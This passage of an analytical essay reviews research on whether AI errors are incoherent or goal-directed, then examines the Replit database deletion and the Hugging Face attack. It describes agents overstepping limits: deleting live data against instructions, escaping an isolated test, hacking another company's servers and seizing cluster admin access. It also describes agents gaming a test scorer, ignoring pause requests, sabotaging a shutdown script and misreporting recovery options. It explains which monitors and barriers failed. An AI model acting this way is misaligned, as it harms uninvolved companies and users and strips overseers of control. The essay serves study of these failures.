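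Sohl-Dickstein identifies one advantage of incoherence, that people are likely to notice it. A supercoherent machine with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until a treacherous turn, whereas a hot mess would misbehave throughout its development. This helps only if the machine really is a mess, since a clever enough machine could pretend to be one. People can also notice a problem without being able to control it. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory*, Sohl-Dickstein later described losing control of a collection of hot messes as a worryingly plausible risk.

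### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The essay called for objective measurements to replace the rankings. Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helped produce some of these measurements. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into a consistent part and an inconsistent part.

The same split applies to kitchen scales. Suppose a bag of flour weighs 500 grams. A set of scales that reads 550 every time has only *bias*, because its average reading is wrong but its readings never vary. A set that reads 450 half the time and 550 the other half has only *variance*, because its readings vary but their average is right. Every reading on both sets is 50 grams out, so both have an average squared error of 50² = 2,500. A third set that reads 500 half the time and 600 the other half has both bias and variance. Its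 average is 50 grams too high, its readings fall 50 grams either side of that average, and its average squared error is (0² + 100²) / 2 = 5,000.

In general:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The first set of scales has an error-incoherence of 0, the second has 1, and the third has 2,500 / 5,000 = 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues apply this to an AI model by asking it the same question many times and comparing its answers with the correct one. They associate bias with a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with a hot mess.

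Their formula for software tests has an odd consequence, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose a model passes a single test with probability *p*, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then:

- error = 1 − *p*, because each failure is out by 1 and each pass by 0
- bias² = (1 − *p*)², because the average score is *p* and the right score is 1
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)
- error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

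On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and a model that always fails scores 0. The model that always fails counts as perfectly coherent, even if it writes a different broken program on every attempt, because the test records only that each program failed.

The measure is more informative across many tests, because the researchers total the variance and the error over all the tests before dividing the variance by the error. Two models could each pass 90% of their attempts on a set of ten tests. If one passes nine of the tests every time and always fails the tenth, all its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the other passes each test nine times out of ten, its error-incoherence is 0.9. The difference matters to an engineer because the first model has a specific fault to find, while the second might pass a failed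 test if she ran it again.

### Thirty answers to every question

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models at or near the frontier in summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which anyone can download in several sizes. All of these models can reason at length before answering.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software faults to repair, and questions about safety, such as how a model would feel about being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula that compares probabilities, and other versions of it gave similar results. They assumed that the official answers and tests were always right, so if a test wrongly rejected good code, the model's failures would count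 as bias.

The study's most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the work. Models' errors were less consistent on questions where they wrote more while reasoning, and on software repairs that took them more actions. For the multiple-choice safety questions, though, the researchers show only the sets with a noticeable trend. They also print a series of Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected, which switch between A and B almost every time. They chose it because it was one of the most variable examples in the data.

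The researchers acknowledge that longer reasoning usually means a harder question, since the models were also less accurate on questions that drew longer reasoning. They therefore split each model's attempts at the same question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less coherent. An unusually long answer may just be a sign that the model was already in difficulty.

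Another possible explanation lies in the questions rather than the models. Some questions may have only one answer that anyone can justify briefly, but several that a long argument could make plausible. Long attempts at such a question would produce more varied answers than short ones, whoever made them. Comparing attempts at the same question can't rule this out, because the link between length and variety would arise within a single question.

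The researchers found higher error-incoherence on harder questions, which means the models often got those questions right on some attempts and wrong on others instead of failing every time. A simpler objection is that models obviously make more random mistakes on harder tasks, but the result isn't quite that trivial. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so making the test harder would *lower* it.

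### Do bigger models make less consistent errors?

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

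The rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may also be less worrying than it sounds. If a small model passes a hard test 10% of the time and a larger one passes it 50% of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 simply because the larger model is better.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer trend from tiny models they trained themselves to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models learned from examples of correct steps, then had to travel the whole way using their own predictions. As the models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

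The experiment tries to separate having the right goal from being good at reaching it. But a small model that misses the lowest point because its sums are wrong also has bias, and so does a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question because it never learned the chemistry. In both cases the bias comes from a lack of competence and is no evidence that the model has an unintended goal.

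Correcting its errors can also make a model more consistent. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *n* answers divided the variance by *n* and left the bias unchanged. If a model starts with equal amounts of squared bias and variance, averaging ten answers reduces its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. Averaging works well for exam questions but badly for actions that nobody can undo, such as a warehouse robot emptying the building.

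### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", so the plant melts down.

The researchers give two theoretical reasons for expecting this. First, small errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, which is plausible and fits the finding on length. Second, they point out that language models aren't naturally *optimisers*, systems that steadily push some quantity as high or low as possible. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave involve optimising a fixed goal, so nobody should expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort.

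The second reason would also count against systems that write grammatical English, which are a tiny fraction of all possible systems too. Companies build those all the time, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Developers are working hard to build AI that can finish long and difficult jobs.

On the industrial-accident view, AI can be dangerous, and Sohl-Dickstein says in his essay that work on alignment still matters. Hägele and colleagues think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified training goals, and less about restraining a perfect optimiser that has acquired a goal of its own.

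### The argument over "incoherence"

The study originally called its measure simply "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that the name invites readers to confuse a technical ratio with the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The measure rates this model as almost completely incoherent because almost all its error is variance. But the model makes hardly any errors, and nothing about it suggests that it would be bad at pursuing a goal. The same measure rates a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as extremely coherent.

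Another reader added that good players often vary their behaviour on purpose. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an opponent can't predict your next move. A measure that counts all variation as error would give a perfect player a worse score.

RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he thought most of the experiments on size showed no change or the opposite. For example, in one comparison of Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He at first overstated this, and corrected his post after a reader, David Johnston, objected.

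Johnston disliked the word too, but he gave the best defence of the study. People who fear misaligned AI often expect goal misgeneralisation in very capable machines, meaning that in new situations the machines would keep their skills but pursue a goal other than the intended one. Johnston argued that such machines should fail consistently, because a good planner would take the best route to its goal every time. The CoinRun agent failed in this way. If capable models fail at random, that counts against the theory.

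RobertM answered that a machine planning a treacherous turn might look friendly and "incoherent" while anyone was measuring it. That is possible, but it isn't a reason to ignore the measurements altogether. Johnston seems about right in calling the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

Error-incoherence also lumps together failures that need different remedies. Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to touch its customer records, and hours later the agent changes one. It may have lost track of the instruction, as the reasoning model in the foggy mazes lost track of dead ends it had already seen. It may never have checked whether the file contained customer records. Or it may have remembered the instruction, recognized the record, and changed it anyway. Engineers could start to distinguish these cases by repeating the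 instruction just before the decision, then prompting the agent to check the file first. If it still changed the record, the fault would probably lie in its priorities.

### What the researchers changed

One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that some of his criticisms were right. The author said that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study did not measure how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

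The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout, though the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the old word. In the blog post, the researchers changed "Our results are evidence" to "Our results are a piece of evidence". They also narrowed a heading's claim from scale not implying supercoherence to scale not implying more coherent *errors*. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and they added a paragraph on the limits of the method. They kept their main inference, and in the abstract they still predict that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

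### Contradictions that are harder to excuse

In a follow-up study from October 2026, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues question whether varied answers are a sign of incoherence. They point out that a perfectly coherent agent can give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because the agent has no preference.

They give an example of each from earlier research. In one, models were told to finish a series of problems and to allow a script to shut them down, but some sabotaged the script. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. In the other, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so its earlier choices may have reflected indifference.

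Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that they thought a coherent agent would answer consistently. One question was whether it is all right to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into positions that no agent could sincerely hold at the same time. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that splits its answers evenly between two positions scores 2.

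The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Models that researchers had trained to misbehave did much worse. One of them, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, scored about 2.4. When the researchers asked it who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one.

This gives some support to the sceptics' idea that a system badly designed in one way tends to be badly designed in others. The insecure-code model also got worse at school mathematics, answering 78% of the questions correctly where the original answered 94%. But the connection isn't reliable. Another version, trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, frequently contradicted itself but was as good at mathematics as before. It sometimes said it was Hitler, but was equally likely to say that the *user* was. And when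 the researchers trained models to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in ordinary training data restored their consistency. The confusion may therefore come more from crude training than from bad aims, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from the hot mess study. Most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend, with larger models answering more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that people should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. By these measures they do, so the condition he described may already be met.

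Their evidence has limits too. A good score on short, clear questions doesn't show that a model would stay consistent through a week's work, so it doesn't refute the finding about long tasks. The researchers also chose questions they thought had clear answers, and companies tend to have trained their models to give settled replies to such questions. Research on coherent preferences, which protect an agent from a money pump, is also mixed. Graham and colleagues cite one study in which larger models' choices fitted a utility function better, and another in which models of every ability often failed to choose an improved version of an option they had preferred.

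### Random failures and catastrophic ones

The study largely leaves out failures like the literal robot's, which is its main limitation for the dispute about bad design. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, as with the CoinRun agent. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted, as with the literal robot. They think their tasks involved little of the second, because an exam answer or a software test is a fairly clear target. Where the training goal is wrong, they worry that the second kind of bias would dominate as models improved, because the other errors would shrink while it remained.

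So the paper doesn't support the claim that a capable AI with a badly specified goal would be too muddled to pursue it. If anything, its authors worry that such an AI would pursue the goal.

The measure also compares separate attempts, but a single attempt could cause a catastrophe. If an agent settled on a different goal each time someone started it, and pursued that goal skilfully until someone stopped it, its results would vary enormously and its error-incoherence would be high. Yet on any given day it might be as single-minded as Omohundro's chess robot. Johnston doubts that such an agent would be stable, because whatever made it choose a new goal today could make it choose another tomorrow. That instability would be much less of a problem for an attack that takes an afternoon than for a plan that takes years.

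Rare failures are also hard to catch in testing. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, most tests with 30 samples will miss it. But if people run the agent a million times, they should expect about 100 disasters.

The findings partly support sceptics, at least for the models of 2025. A plan to take over the world would require a very long series of actions, and these models became less consistent as their tasks grew longer. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). But the same weakness stops an agent from finishing long jobs for customers, so developers have a strong reason to fix it.

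Until they do, disorganisation protects people best against harms that require a long plan. It offers little protection when a single wrong action can cause the harm, such as deleting data that nobody has backed up.

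## The Replit database deletion and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. A year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Replit's agent was unreliable, and Replit had given it more access than it needed. OpenAI's agents were very good at hacking, but they had the wrong aim and the barriers meant to contain them failed.

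### Replit's code freeze

Replit runs an online service where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It still deleted his production database, the kind that holds the live data a business depends on rather than a test copy.

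When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "violated explicit instructions, destroyed months of work" and "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked. It also told him he couldn't get the data back, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin says Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, worked after all. The Stack notes that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback covers database changes.

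The confession is poor evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation, and "I panicked" is what a person might say. The agent may have lost track of the freeze, failed to notice which database it was changing, or noticed both and gone ahead. Its false statement about the rollback is just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known about the recovery options.

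The agent certainly ran, but nobody has shown that it was pursuing a goal that conflicted with Lemkin's, so there is no good reason to compare it to the literal warehouse robot. It is more like the clumsy one, since it destroyed work it was supposed to help with and then gave bad advice about repairing the damage. It could do more harm than the clumsy robot, which only drops boxes, because it could delete a business's data.

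### How access set the size of the harm

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. Over a weekend, the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their production databases. It also improved the rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their live code.

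These changes limit what an agent can reach and make its mistakes easier to undo, but they don't make the agent more careful. Suppose an agent deletes something important in one session out of 1,000. A company that runs 50 sessions a week will lose data about every 20 weeks. If engineers make the agent ten times as reliable, that becomes about every 200 weeks, but if the provider has 1,000 such customers, about five of them will still lose data each week. If the provider instead confines the agent to a practice copy, mistakes will be as frequent as before, but each will set the customer back by perhaps an afternoon's work.

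The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, which protects data only if the agent follows it. A locked database is safe even if the agent doesn't, just as a locked bay door stops a robot with the wrong goal. Lemkin already knew the principle as a rule for people, and wrote that never touching the production database was the first rule his chief technology officer ever taught him.

An agent that can't change live data can't repair it either, so companies will keep being tempted to let agents change it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by the security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, describes an incident in April 2026 in which an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem, tried to solve it, and deleted the company's database along with all its backups. Lemkin got his data back because an earlier version survived, but this company had much less to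 recover from because the agent could reach the backups too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a *flag*, which proves that it got in.

In early July 2026, OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. By 8 July, some of them had set up an unauthorised message board. OpenAI later invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' records with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over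 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Before the company shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

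### What the agents were after

METR found that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it, whereas Raghavan and Schneier write that the model broke in to steal the answers. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the flaws. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained each flag.

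METR used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 were classified as interested in both. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and it warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions.

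The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained a flag, so they could have gotten full marks by submitting the flags they already had, without attacking another company. If the scorer had worked as they believed, finding out more about it would have been a sensible way to cheat. Their mistake was similar to that of the model in the mazes, whose wrong moves were often correct according to its own inaccurate map.

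They also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. So they didn't achieve the goal they pursued, though they were extremely competent at breaking into computers, which was only a means to it. An agent can therefore be dangerous without being good at achieving its final goal, because it can do a great deal of harm with the steps it is good at.

### Did they know?

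In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The article drew on Hugging Face's account of the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR's report a month later contradicts the first half of Fortune's claim. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, but METR had about 1,300 records that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but decided to carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Google DeepMind counts a case as misalignment only if a system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, and this attack fits that definition.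 The Replit deletion may have been what DeepMind calls a mistake.

A few agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet agents on the same board were breaking into a company's servers. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

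These findings depend largely on AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The records were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to these agents. METR caught them making errors and worried that they described the attackers too charitably, which would mean the attackers behaved worse than its report suggests. It didn't catch any of the agents lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

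### A disorganised crowd

The agents didn't act together on a single plan. OpenAI describes some of them ignoring requests to pause and blocking one another's work. One agent doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, though it had no reason to think the other was entitled to give it.

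Some agents abandoned their own tasks and volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but might give the other agents useful information. METR found cases where the experiment did end the volunteer's run.

On the industrial-accident view, an agent this disorganised should struggle to complete a long series of difficult steps, but a large group of agents is more likely to succeed. Suppose each agent has only a 1% chance of getting past some obstacle. If 700 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Any agent that succeeds can then post its method for the rest. Real agents running on the same model will tend to fail in the same places, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, errors accumulate less over a long series of steps when hundreds of agents can retry each step and share what works.

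### Which safeguards failed

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and away from the internet, and both barriers failed. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but it included a shared service with its own internet access and previously unknown flaws, which the agents found. OpenAI now says that no single control should ever be assumed to hold, and it is adding several independent layers of control.

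Other safeguards weren't switched on. OpenAI runs hacking tests without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, because it reasonably wants to know everything a model can do. But the tests also lacked the standard instructions that tell models to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

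A hundredfold reduction is less comforting when a company runs many agents. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack something they shouldn't, that is 2,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves 20. At Hugging Face, one agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others followed.

OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably right, since the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But the estimate comes from the company whose safeguards failed, and by then it knew what to look for.

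Finally, people saw warnings but didn't stop the tests. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

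Kruel expected people to catch bad goals early, in weaker systems. OpenAI's staff did see the fault early, and they corrected the security flaws they had found. But the managers in charge of the response didn't realize that the agents were working together, so nobody corrected the coordination.

### Four places to put the blame

Anyone asking which part of the design failed has at least four candidates: the test, the training, the model and the operator.

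Impossible tasks in the test clearly set the trouble off. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. But people will always give agents some tasks that can't be done, usually by accident. In early May, OpenAI had asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files while blocking its access to the internet. Nobody had intended that task to be impossible, and the agent also tried to get past its restrictions.

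OpenAI's investigation points most clearly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular date, but its tool couldn't set dates. It gave itself control over more of the computer, changed the date, and was rewarded again. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both of which are useful in a product. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed", because it has shown that the behaviour became more common during training but hasn't retrained the model without those rewards. METR wasn't asked to look at training.

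This failure resembles the literal robot's more than the CoinRun agent's, because the reward itself was sometimes wrong. OpenAI's graders sometimes rewarded cheating, so training could teach a model to cheat.

The third candidate is the model itself. A reader of one investigator's personal account in Planned Obsolescence replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are all useful for that. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't assume the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. But it doesn't explain why most agents joined the attack while a few running on the same model called it unethical and left.

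Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the operator, OpenAI, which "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts much of this, but its technical report also calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents had been leaving messages for one another since May and rebuilt their message board almost as soon as OpenAI erased it.

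These explanations are largely compatible. Training probably explains most of what the agents were trying to do, and the operator's choices explain why they could do it to Hugging Face. OpenAI might well have stopped the attack by running its monitoring software, but it would still have had a model that cheats when it gets stuck and so needs more safeguards than a better model would.

OpenAI has started to work on both. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in every test and training run that lets them use tools. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken.

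### Failing by carrying on

Raghavan and Schneier observe that software usually fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, whereas AI agents increasingly fail "by continuing down a path you don't want". In the spreadsheet task, an ordinary program that couldn't open the linked files would have shown an error message and stopped, but the agent kept looking for another way to get them.

Ordinary software can also carry on when it shouldn't. A payroll program that reads the wrong column may use employee numbers as salaries. But if it finds an account locked, it won't look for a way round the lock. An agent might, because its customers are paying for its ability to get round obstacles.

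The argument that badly designed machines are harmless is a good one for machines that fail like the dead robot, and most people's experience of faulty software is of that kind. When software stops at a problem, the fault often protects everyone else from whatever the software would have done next. A fault doesn't provide that protection when an agent treats it as one more obstacle to get past.

Raghavan and Schneier propose measuring this kind of failure with a *genie coefficient*, defined as how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. The name refers to the genies in stories who grant wishes exactly as worded. In one of their examples, an agent gets somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Suppose a second agent had instead reported that the class was full. A test that counts completed bookings would give the first agent 1 and the second 0.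 The genie coefficient would be high for the first and close to zero for the second, so it would rank the second agent as better, as most gym members would.

To calculate the coefficient, someone has to decide what the person meant. This is easy for a gym class but harder for an instruction such as "reduce costs", where the manager may not know what she would accept until she sees it. Raghavan and Schneier acknowledge that nobody can fully specify what they want, and that people use judgement to decide what is reasonable, as juries do. A panel of people could presumably rate an agent's actions this way, though they would often disagree.

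The coefficient also doesn't measure how much harm to expect. An agent that deletes a practice database against instructions has drifted just as far from what its user meant as one that deletes the production database. Anyone using the coefficient to decide whether an agent is safe would also need a list of what the agent can access.

The genie comparison fits the gym booking better than it fits Replit or Hugging Face. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to make an exception for food. But Lemkin had told the Replit agent to leave his project alone, and OpenAI's instructions were to use only the specified flaw. Both agents broke stated rules, so more carefully worded instructions might not have helped.

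Raghavan and Schneier also write that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. Many of the agents at Hugging Face seem to have grasped it, since they wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried it out anyway. Bensinger's genie has the same fault of understanding what people want without acting on it.

### Short of a catastrophe

Neither incident was close to a malignant failure. Lemkin recovered his data. Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems for a few days, and the agents took a limited amount of private data. Both cases are therefore better evidence of how AI agents cause harm in general than of whether one could end the world.

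Some of the behavior Omohundro predicted did occur in the Hugging Face attack. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared computers or login details, beyond any particular clue they hoped to find. OpenAI also reports that some agents began to gather access and information because these might be useful to the group later. These instrumental goals were strong enough to bring hundreds of agents into an attack that most of them had no clear plan for using, although LeCun expected such goals to be much weaker than built-in ones.

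Other parts of Omohundro's account are missing here. The agents that volunteered for risky experiments gave up their own runs for the group, like Pinker's bee. The agents wrote a lot about getting past automatic checks but very little about deceiving people, and there is no sign that they were trying to achieve anything beyond passing a test. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so that question remains open.

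The investigator who wrote for Planned Obsolescence called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The attack shows that capable agents with a trivial goal can get out of a test and harm people who have nothing to do with it. But one incident is very little evidence for predicting whether there will be another warning before something worse.

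The attack on Hugging Face ended because Hugging Face shut the agents out and because many of them had all stopped running at once the day before, for reasons METR couldn't establish. OpenAI hadn't yet realised that its agents were responsible. Some of them turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. An alert went off that day, and OpenAI began shutting the tests down. Its staff could still do that, which they probably couldn't in a malignant failure.
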